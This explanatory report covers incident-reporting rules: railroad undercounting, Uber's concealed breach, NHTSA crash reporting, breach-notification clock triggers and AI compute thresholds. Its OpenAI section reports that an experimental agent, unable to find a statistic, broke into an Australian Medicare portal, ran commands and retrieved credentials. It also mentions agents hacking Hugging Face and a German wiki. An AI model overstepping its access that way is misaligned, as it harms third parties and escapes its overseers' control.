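GAO blamed poor procedures and did not accuse the railroads of cheating. The railroads' safety offices often failed to check with the claims department on how long a worker had been away, or with the repair shop on what a locomotive would cost to fix. Nearly all the errors made accidents look smaller, but that does not prove intent, because early repair estimates may tend to be low and nobody can count all the lost days until the worker returns.

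Still, nobody at a railroad had much reason to look for a higher figure that would only lead to another report. At Conrail, another large railroad, operations managers had a reason to keep injury reports low because they were competing for safety awards. FRA checked 18 percent of Conrail's injury records in 1987 and found 164 unreported injuries, from which it projected that Conrail should have reported 2,417 injuries instead of 1,644. FRA attributed this partly to the staff who reported injuries not being independent enough of those managers.

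Honest reporting could also bring a railroad more inspections, because FRA used the reports to decide where to send inspectors. A railroad that counted its accidents properly could look more dangerous than one that undercounted them.

Railroads were supposed to correct a report if the actual damage was significantly different, but FRA had not defined "significant". An Amtrak official took it to mean a difference of more than $10,000, and a CSX official more than $1,000. But Amtrak corrected only one of the 13 reports in the sample that were off by more than $10,000, and CSX corrected none of the 18 that were off by more than $1,000.

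Better procedures seem to have worked where railroads adopted them. In 1987 FRA found 27 missing injury reports at Burlington Northern, which then linked its safety computers to its claims computers. A check the following February found no further errors. But FRA could not order other railroads to do the same. Its inspectors could cite a railroad for each missing report they found, and the railroad complied by filing that report.

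GAO's *Railroad Safety* (1989), a web page that tracks the audit's recommendations, lists all five as implemented, which seems to overstate what FRA did. GAO had wanted inspectors to be able to take action against railroads with poor procedures, but the page records that FRA wrote to the railroads asking them to review their procedures. Some years later, in *Improving Track Safety*, GAO was still urging FRA to make its accident and injury data more reliable.

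A 1996 rule, summarised in FRA's *Railroad Accident Reporting*, required railroads to adopt internal procedures for accurate reporting and to keep records of accidents and injuries that fall below the reporting criteria. Inspectors can therefore review the accidents a railroad decided not to report and check whether any were understated.

Unlike the Treasury's cash threshold, FRA's moves with wages and equipment prices. For years, its formula wrongly treated each one-point rise in the equipment price index as a 1 percent price increase, which was correct only when the index stood at its 1982 level of 100. When the index rose from 200 to 204, prices had risen 2 percent, but the formula counted 4 percent. By 2018 the formula gave a threshold of $11,400, when a correct calculation would have given $10,000. The published figure was $10,700 because FRA had left the threshold unchanged for two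 years. Accidents that cost between $10,000 and $10,700 went unreported because of FRA's error, without any railroad acting to avoid reporting them. FRA proposed a correction in 2019 and published a revised method in December 2020.

### Uber's $100,000 bug bounty

The railroads mostly got a number wrong, while Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, deliberately changed what an event was called. McKeown (2025) set out the facts of his case for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Sullivan*.

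In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code publicly visible on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and used it to download information about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating Uber's data security. Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, in 2015. He gave a presentation to FTC staff, testified about Uber's encryption and supervised some of the company's written answers.

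In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same type of key and used it in much the same way. They downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people and, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, the personal details of 57 million customers. The data was unencrypted.

Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and some of his staff tracked the hackers down and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It described the hack as "research" under Uber's bug bounty programme and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data. Companies use such programmes to reward outside researchers who report security flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data.

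Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement. He did not tell the company's general counsel, but led other employees to believe that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach, which had stayed hidden for more than a year.

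A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. In 2023, a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the hackers had not committed a felony for him to conceal. Hacking is a crime if it is done without authorisation, and he said the agreement had authorised it retroactively. McKeown rejected this because hackers must have permission when they enter a system, so their crime "could not be laundered through an NDA". She added that if companies could change the terms afterwards, they could also withdraw permission from an honest researcher and make lawful work a crime retroactively. Thieves, she said, could also steal data and demand new terms along with the ransom.

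Sullivan also said he had reasonably believed that the agreement made the hack lawful. The court noted that an agreement meant to make the hack lawful would have described what had happened, including the download. A year later, Sullivan still called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email. He had also helped prosecute a hacking case himself.

Sullivan's argument about the obstruction charge matters more for reporting laws, because these usually put the duty on an organisation, while an employee decides what to call the event. He said that the jury might have convicted him just for staying silent, when he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not decide whether silence alone would have been enough. Both sides accepted that Uber had a duty to disclose the breach, and the court was certain that any jury that convicted Sullivan must also have found that he caused Uber to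 violate that duty.

The court upheld both convictions in March 2025, then issued an amended opinion and refused a rehearing in November. Sullivan asked the U.S. Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the case, according to the docket in *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). He filed a further brief in June, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026).

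The Uber case is a warning to anyone who relabels an event to hide it, but it depended on unusual facts. Prosecutors could charge obstruction because the FTC was already investigating Uber, and misprision because the hackers had committed a felony. If a company's own product caused an accident and no agency were asking about it, neither charge would be available. The cover-up also came to light only after Uber changed its chief executive.

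Some disputes over such a label would be less clear. The court left open whether a bug bounty programme can authorise researchers in advance, so a company might honestly treat some intrusions as research. Uber's case was clear because the hackers had no permission when they got in and they downloaded the data.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The United States already has an incident-reporting regime with numerical criteria for one kind of AI. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that were driving themselves or helping the driver. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a renewal notice for the scheme, gives a count of 106 companies and a forecast of about 9,600 reports and updates a year.

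NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, distinguishes two kinds of technology. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system, which covers Levels 3 to 5, can do all the driving, at least in some conditions. The table shows the duties under the order. Each row leaves out crashes covered by the rows above it.

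| What happened in the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A truck towed a vehicle away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
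| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

NHTSA requires more crash reporting for automated systems than for Level 2 systems because automated systems drive without a human. This gives companies a reason to classify an automated system as Level 2. NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that companies had classified automated systems as Level 2 and Level 2 systems as automated. Since the mistakes went both ways, confusion probably explains at least some of them. A company can't classify a prototype as Level 2 just because a safety driver sits behind the wheel during tests, since the order counts the prototype as an automated system if the finished version is meant to be one.

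### Thirty seconds before the crash

A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. The system may be off at the moment of impact because it returned control to the driver when it met something it couldn't handle, or because the driver saw the danger and took over. A rule based only on the moment of impact would attribute these crashes to the driver.

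Carmakers have asked for a five-second window in place of the present 30-second one. If a system hands over control eight seconds before the car hits a barrier and the airbags go off, the manufacturer has to report the crash under the present rule but would not under a five-second one. With the shorter window, a manufacturer could also avoid some reports by making its system hand over a few seconds earlier, which would not make the car any safer. This would hardly work with a 30-second window, because a car at 105 kilometres an hour covers about 875 metres in that time and a system would rarely detect a coming crash so far ahead.

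NHTSA does not accuse anyone of doing this. It justifies the 30 seconds as allowing for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car are driving. It also wants new reports to be comparable with old ones. The order also covers failed attempts to switch the system on, so a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the system did not engage.

The long window does catch some crashes unrelated to automation. A driver might turn the system off, drive normally for 25 seconds and then run into the car in front. But NHTSA estimates that a report takes about two hours, and filing one is not an admission of fault. Filing an unnecessary report seems better than having to argue about whether the driver or the system was in control.

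### The June 2025 changes

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They now have five. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains the change by noting that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most noteworthy crashes.

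The same amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. The original rules, set out in NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), required monthly reports of all other crashes involving automated driving systems, however minor. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a company no longer has to report, for example, a crash in which another vehicle hits an automated one, if the crash causes less than $1,000 of damage and has no serious consequences.

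The company must estimate whether the damage is "reasonably expected" to exceed $1,000, much as a railroad supervisor estimates damage beside the track. A low estimate is less useful to the company, though, because it must still report a crash with damage under $1,000 if its vehicle hit something or was the only one involved. Understating the damage helps only if another vehicle hit the company's vehicle and nothing more serious happened.

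NHTSA chose these limits to filter out cases in which someone runs into a stationary automated vehicle, though it accepts that automation can contribute to such crashes. For example, a robotaxi might stop for no reason in a traffic lane and another car might bump into it. If the repair costs $800, NHTSA gets no report, so it may not notice a pattern of such crashes until one injures someone. This is still a reasonable trade. After reading thousands of reports, NHTSA has found that those about minor collisions are less likely to be useful, and it says it can also learn of problems from complaints and the news.

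Two other changes reduced paperwork but also removed checks. Companies used to file a report every month even if they had nothing to declare, and now they don't have to. A false statement that there were no crashes is easier to prove and punish than a missing report, which may be an oversight. NHTSA also used to receive separate reports of the same crash from, for example, the carmaker and its software supplier. Now one report is enough unless the companies have materially different information. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion, but a second report can also reveal that the first was wrong.

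### The 2026 renewal

In its 2026 notice, NHTSA asked to renew its approval to collect crash reports for three years and proposed no new changes to the order. The "modifications" mentioned in the notice are those from June 2025. American agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from the public, and the last approval for the crash reports, in March 2023, was for three years. Renewal matters because people do not have to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. NHTSA received 14 comments, most of them supportive, and kept the order as it was. It plans to turn the order, which lasts until 2028, into a regulation.

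The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the American market, argued for much lighter reporting. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems, exclude minor damage and adopt the five-second window from a United Nations regulation, which it described as the European approach. It noted that one common form of Level 2 assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025. The order was written for a new technology but will soon apply to most new cars, and the Alliance thinks a duty on that scale should go through the full rulemaking process.

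The Alliance also disputed NHTSA's burden estimate of 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 per company. That figure covers only the reports companies file, but a carmaker has to check every crash it hears about to see whether it must be reported. Under a separate early-warning scheme, carmakers sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. Not all of them involved cars with driver assistance, but the number is several times the 3,704 Level 2 crash reports NHTSA expects each year.

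The objection about screening costs is good, and NHTSA does not really answer it by saying that its estimates are averages. The case for dropping Level 2 is weaker. The Alliance says that NHTSA would still have the early-warning reports and consumer complaints, but the early-warning reports arrive only every three months and do not show whether a car had driver assistance. NHTSA also says that it has used the Level 2 crash reports in numerous investigations.

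Consumer Reports (2026), a product-testing organisation, supported renewal but criticised the order for requiring too little. A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, so a carmaker that collects less crash data has fewer crashes to report. Federal investigators found that Ford's data programmes were not designed to transmit crash data from cars using BlueCruise, its Level 2 system. Ford learned of two fatal crashes weeks late, one from social media and the other from the investigators.

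NHTSA replied, correctly, that notice can come from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, but this does not help if no news of a crash reaches the company. NHTSA warns on its web page that a manufacturer with advanced data systems may report more crashes than one without them because it knows about more. Consumer Reports wanted to require any company with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles to identify and report crashes. This would remove the advantage of not looking for crashes, although NHTSA would have to decide how hard a company must look.

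Consumer Reports also objected that companies can ask NHTSA to keep their written account of a crash confidential. Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check how a company described the crash, though it does not help the company mislead NHTSA, which still sees the full text.

### Facts that are hard to relabel

The crash order relies mainly on facts that a company cannot easily change. According to the Alliance, the most common reason for a report is now airbag deployment, and the owner, the police and the insurer may all know whether an airbag deployed. A repair cost is much easier to adjust, because the company can choose which estimate to use.

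| Fact | Who usually decides or records it first | Who else may be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| A death | Doctors and public officials | Relatives, police, reporters |
| An airbag deployment | The car | Owner, police, repair shop, insurer |
| The cost of damage | The reporting company | Repair shop, which may belong to the company |
| The severity of an injury at work | The employer | The worker, a doctor, the claims department |
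| The cause of a crash | The reporting company | Investigators, if they get the data |
| Whether an intrusion was an attack or research | The company's security team and lawyers | The hackers, who may have signed an agreement to keep quiet |

NHTSA mostly avoids asking what caused a crash, the question a company could most easily answer in its own favour. A company must report a qualifying crash whether or not it thinks its software was to blame. An allegation is enough to require a report, so the company cannot wait until it has verified the facts. Penalties for not reporting can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

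A crash is reportable only if it was severe enough and the driver-assistance system was engaged in the 30 seconds before it. A death is hard to hide, but often only the car's data can show whether the system was engaged, and many Level 2 cars record little of that data. If the driver says the system was on, the company has to report the crash even if it disagrees. If the driver never mentions the system and the car kept no record, a fatal crash can go unreported without anyone having lied.

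## Delaying the start of the reporting clock

A carmaker's deadline for reporting a crash runs from the moment it has notice of the crash, so Ford could still meet the deadline for the two fatal crashes it heard about weeks after they happened. The moment from which a deadline runs is called the clock trigger. Under a law that allows 72 hours, a report may arrive three days or three months after the incident, depending on the trigger.

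An organisation that wants to delay a report can usually do so without missing the deadline, either by investigating slowly or by avoiding the decision that would start the clock.

### Five clock triggers

The table gives one law for each common trigger, in rough order from the earliest to the latest.

| Clock trigger | Law | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | US rule on cash reports | "within 15 days following the day on which the reportable transaction occurred" |
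| Discovery | US rule on health-data breaches | "in no case later than 60 calendar days after discovery of a breach" |
| Awareness | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | "not later than 72 hours after having become aware of it" |
| Reasonable belief | Australia's Privacy Act | "as soon as practicable" once aware of "reasonable grounds to believe" that a notifiable breach has happened |
| Formal determination | US securities rule on cyber incidents | Four business days after an incident is "determined by the registrant to be material" |

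A reporting clock is hardest to delay when it starts at the event itself, because the start doesn't depend on what anyone knows. This works for cash reports, since a bank will almost certainly notice a customer handing over $12,000, but it would work badly for computer intrusions because the deadline could pass before anyone noticed the hacker.

A discovery trigger avoids this problem but gives organisations a reason not to look for breaches. The US health-data rule addresses this by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The organisation is also treated as knowing what any employee or agent knows, apart from the person who committed the breach. A security chief like Uber's Joseph Sullivan therefore could not delay the clock by keeping a breach from the company's lawyers.

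The GDPR's clock starts when an organisation becomes aware of a breach. European regulators interpret this as having a reasonable degree of certainty that personal data has been compromised, which leaves time for a short investigation first. Where the clock starts at reasonable belief, it can start even later, depending on what the organisation must believe. In Australia, a breach is generally notifiable only if it is likely to cause serious harm, so a company may know that a hacker got in but still be working out whether it has to report the breach.

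Formal determination gives the organisation the most control, because the clock waits for its own decision.

### One breach, five due dates

In a hypothetical example, a hacker copies patient records from a listed hospital company on Monday, March 2, 2026. Security software flags the traffic on March 9, but nobody reads the alert until March 23, when an engineer confirms the theft. On March 30, investigators find that the files include psychiatric notes, so serious harm is likely. The company's disclosure committee meets on April 20 and decides that the incident is material.

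The third column of the table gives every trigger the same three-day deadline. The last column uses each law's actual deadline, as if that law covered this breach.

| Clock trigger | Clock starts | Due after three days | Due under the law's own period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | March 2 | March 5 | March 17 |
| Discovery, with reasonable diligence | March 9 | March 12 | May 8 |
| Awareness | March 23 | March 26 | March 26 |
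| Reasonable belief | March 30 | April 2 | About April 2 |
| Formal determination | April 20 | April 23 | April 24 |

With identical deadlines, the due dates are up to 49 days apart. Whether lawmakers allowed three days or six would make much less difference. The first two due dates in the third column also fall before anyone at the company knows about the breach. This is unavoidable with an occurrence trigger, but under the discovery trigger it is the company's fault for leaving an alert unread for two weeks.

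The length of the deadline still matters. The health-data rule has the second-earliest trigger but the latest due date, because it allows up to 60 days. The law also forbids unreasonable delay within that period, but an organisation that files on day 59 can usually point to something it was still checking as the reason.

The April 2 date for Australia is based on the assumption that "as soon as practicable" means three days at most, which is how a court applied the phrase in the Australian Clinical Labs case.

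### Waiting for a finding of materiality

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the securities rule in 2023. The clock starts when a company decides that an incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Starting the clock with this decision makes sense because a company that has just found an intruder often can't tell whether the damage is trivial or ruinous, and investors gain little from hearing about every stolen password.

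The obvious way to exploit the rule is to postpone deciding whether an incident is material, so the SEC required companies to decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". In explaining the rule, the SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as a board committee putting off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or a company rewriting its incident procedures to give itself longer. Once a company has decided that an incident is material, it must file even if its investigation is unfinished, and amend the filing later to add any missing details.

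These safeguards add a standard to a bright-line rule. Judging whether a company took too long to decide is much harder than checking whether it filed within four business days of the decision. In the hospital example, four weeks passed between the engineer's discovery and the committee's finding. The company could say it spent them estimating lawsuits and lost business, and a regulator would need the internal emails to show otherwise.

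### Australian Clinical Labs

The Australian case shows how a court can deal with an organisation that failed to investigate properly and then reported late. Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, bought the assets of a smaller one, Medlab, in December 2021. On or shortly before February 25, 2022, a criminal group attacked Medlab's computers with ransomware and threatened to publish its data.

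*Australian Information Commissioner secures civil penalty for dark web health information leak*, a law firm summary by Jarvis, Sones and Devonshire (2025), describes what followed. The Medlab employee first in charge had no training in responding to a cyberattack. The company hired a contractor, which dismissed the threat as a negotiating tactic, concluded that no data had been taken, and ended its investigation on March 1. On June 16 the group published 86 gigabytes of data about more than 223,000 people on the dark web. Australian Clinical Labs found out the same day but did not notify the privacy regulator until July 10, 24 days later.

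In October 2025 the Federal Court held that the company had reasonable grounds to believe on June 16 that a notifiable breach had happened, and that it could practicably have notified the regulator within two to three days. Its notice was therefore about three weeks late. The notice only has to describe the breach and the type of information involved, and recommend what people should do next. The practicable time depends on the circumstances, so the ruling does not set a three-day deadline for everyone, but a company that wants longer now has to explain why.

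The Privacy Act also requires an organisation to act earlier, once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a notifiable breach. It must then carry out a "reasonable and expeditious" assessment and take all reasonable steps to finish it within 30 days. The contractor had monitored only three of more than 127 affected computers and had not looked into whether this group was likely to have taken data. The court treated the poor assessment as a separate, serious contravention.

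In this part of the case, the contractor finished its assessment within about a week, but the assessment was shallow. It would have complied with a rule that only limited the time for an assessment. This part of the case is nevertheless sometimes described as a case of slow assessment. A&O Shearman's *Privacy Act Wakeup Call* (2025), another law firm's summary, concludes from the judgment that companies have days or short weeks, not months, to assess a suspected breach.

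The court imposed A$5.8 million in civil penalties, the first under the Act. Of this, A$4.2 million was for failing to protect the data, A$800,000 for the inadequate assessment and A$800,000 for the late notice.

Without the separate duty to assess, the company might have benefited from a poor investigation. From March 1 to June 16 it could say that it did not believe anyone had taken data, so the notification clock would not have started for those 107 days. It is unclear whether A$800,000 is enough to deter a larger company from doing the same, but the maximum penalty for a serious interference with privacy has since risen to at least A$50 million.

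### Tesla's late crash reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports after receiving many about crashes from several months or more earlier. For most of these crashes, the order in force at the time required Tesla to report within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis.

Tesla told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem. NHTSA opened the audit to examine the cause and extent of the delays and Tesla's fix, and to check whether any reports were still missing or incomplete. At that point, it had neither accepted Tesla's explanation nor found a violation.

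Whether the reports were legally late depends on when Tesla had notice of each crash. If the cars never sent the crash data, Tesla may not have had notice, and the deadline may not have started until the company heard about the crash in some other way. If the data reached Tesla's servers but a fault kept it from the staff who file reports, Tesla probably had notice, because the order counts information from any source and in any form. Reporting late because of such a fault would be a violation even if the fault was an honest mistake.

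The batch fits Tesla's account fairly well, since a company that repairs a broken data feed would find a backlog of crashes all at once. It would also fit if Tesla had held the reports back and then decided to file them. Only Tesla's internal records, such as when crash data arrived and when employees opened it, could show which happened.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The record of who knew about it and when is unusually detailed because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November.

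OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, reports that one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way to get non-public access to the portal. It then ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

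The main dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which gives them in Canberra time. California was 17 hours behind.

| Event | Canberra | California | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | June 18, about 11 a.m.–noon | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By August 12 | By August 11 or 12 | 54 |
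| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10, 2:42 a.m. | September 9, 9:42 a.m. | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | September 11, 2:12 p.m. | September 10, 9:12 p.m. | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | September 15 | September 14 or 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | About September 19 | About September 18 | 92 |
| The prime minister tells the public | September 24 | September 23 | 97 |

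Because of the time difference, some accounts date the break-in to June 18 and others to June 19. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the gap between the break-in and the email at 84 days because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The actual gap was just under 83 days.

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says that it did not know about the break-in for almost two months. In July its agents hacked into Hugging Face, an American technology firm, and OpenAI then began reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs for similar cases. It found the Australian incidents in mid-August.

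OpenAI first said publicly that it had notified Australian officials after discovering the activity (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). This was true, but it left out the four weeks between discovery and notification. In late September, OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and apologised for its handling of the response. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the statement, OpenAI had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and now accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

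Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He also said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support mandatory reporting of breaches. A manager from its rival Anthropic told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner", though this is easier to promise about another company's incident.

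The first notice was inaccurate even after four weeks of investigation. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or keys. According to the statement later that month, the model had retrieved credentials. If the company had sent a short warning in August and corrected it later, the agency would have been no worse informed and could have started fixing the weakness about four weeks earlier. During those weeks, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

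#### The government's account

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government and called the way it did so unacceptable, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. The company had written to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public about security flaws. The government set up a taskforce and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

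The second complaint is weaker than the first. An inbox for security flaws is a reasonable place to report one, although a company that has broken into a government system should probably also phone the agency. The agency checked the inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the email. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday, September 14. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agency passed the notice to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on September 15.

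The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

#### Whether the delay was deliberate

No published source shows that OpenAI delayed on purpose. The company found the incident through a review it had started itself, and it emailed the agency about two weeks before the story became public. A company trying to hide the incident would have had little reason to send that email.

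There are some grounds for suspicion. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not disclosed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the Medicare breach when they met earlier in September. That would suggest concealment only if Altman already knew about the breach.

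The wiki case makes it harder to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but it is not evidence about what happened in August. Most likely, the company treated the matter as an investigation to finish and gave too little thought to the agency whose server was still open to attack. Wanting all the facts first is a common and fairly respectable motive, but a company that had been stalling would also claim it.

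### Remedies for each kind of delay

In the Medicare case, the effect of a reporting deadline would have depended on what started the clock. Under a three-day deadline that ran from awareness, OpenAI would have had to report by about August 15. If the same deadline had run from the end of the company's investigation, the September email would have been on time.

Neither version would have shortened the longest delay. Of the 92 days before the news reached the prime minister's office, 54 passed before OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in. Shortening a deadline from 72 hours to 24 would have saved two days. The remedy for slow detection is better monitoring, which a law can require or encourage by starting the clock when a diligent company would have known about the incident. A security researcher quoted by Coker thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government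 took to detect the incident.

Diligence is less clearly defined for a company monitoring billions of test runs. Before July, OpenAI could perhaps have argued that nobody expected an agent looking up medicine spending to break into a government server. Not looking would have been much harder to justify after the Hugging Face incident. A review that found the Australian cases within several weeks seems reasonably quick, though live monitoring might have caught the agent in June.

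A clock trigger can fix only the next 29 days of the delay, between the internal record and the email. The best remedy is to require a short first notice soon after the company becomes aware of the event, followed by updates. This works whether the company is stalling or just being thorough, so the regulator does not have to prove a motive. It will produce some false alarms, and companies will sometimes have to withdraw what they first reported.

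Preventing strategic delay takes further measures, because a company that wants to stall can also postpone becoming aware of a reportable event. Australia's separate duty to assess suspected breaches makes this riskier. Requiring companies to keep dated records of who learned what would also help investigators tell whether a report was late because of a broken data feed or a decision to wait. Penalties can be much heavier for deliberate delay than for slowness, but they are only useful if such records exist.

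The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay, and no duty on OpenAI would have shortened them once the email had arrived. Services Australia already had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, but the inbox for outside warnings was checked only once a day. A law that requires urgent reports should name a contact point staffed at all hours, and require it to acknowledge each report and escalate serious ones within a fixed time. If OpenAI had expected an acknowledgement within an hour, it would have known by mid-morning the same day in California that nobody had read its email.

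## Staying outside AI reporting laws through compute and revenue thresholds

No reporting deadline applies if the law does not cover the AI model or the company that made it. AI laws usually define coverage with a coverage threshold, a number that determines whether the law applies to a model or developer. The two main measures are the computing power used to train the model and the developer's revenue.

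After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An incident can fail to meet that threshold because it was the wrong kind of event or because the law doesn't cover the model, in which case it doesn't matter how serious the event was.

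### The thresholds and the duties attached to them

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models". These are large, general-purpose models, known as foundation models, whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, which use the same two thresholds.

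The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this level poses "systemic risk".

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| California: any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
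| California: the same, with revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU: provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that most of California's obligations apply only to large developers, but incident reporting is an exception. A startup with no revenue must report a critical safety incident if it has trained a frontier model. The civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers, so there is little to enforce the startup's duty.

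A California Assembly committee added the revenue threshold, initially $100 million, to avoid overburdening small startups, and the bill's sponsors later raised it to $500 million to address objections. According to a California Assembly (2025) analysis of the final version, the same round of changes excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

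The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. California cannot designate models below its threshold of 10^26, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is outside its definition no matter what the model can do.

### Counting the operations

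A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. The usual approximation is

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve the model. If a model uses only some of its parameters for a given token, only those count.

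Suppose a developer trains a model with 600 billion active parameters on 27 trillion tokens. The total is

*6 × (6 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 9.72 × 10^25*

This is 3 percent below California's threshold. Another trillion tokens would add 3.6 × 10^24 operations and put the model just above it.

A developer can also estimate the total from its hardware:

*training operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved*

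If 25,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40 percent of that, together they do 10^19 operations a second and would take about 112 days to train the model above. If they actually achieved 45 percent over those 112 days, the total would be 1.09 × 10^26 operations, and the model would be over the threshold.

The two methods can also disagree because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during training and computing them again later. Recomputing all of them adds about two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from 6 × parameters × tokens to about 8 × parameters × tokens. For the model above, that is about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. California's definition refers to the "quantity of computing power" used in training but does not specify whether repeated work counts. A developer that uses the standard formula and concludes that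 its model is not covered may therefore be interpreting an unclear rule in good faith.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept both methods and allow an error of up to 30 percent. They also tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so that a company cannot put off the calculation until the model is on sale. SB 53 has a similar safeguard, because it counts a developer as a frontier developer even if it has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

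### Dividing the total into stages

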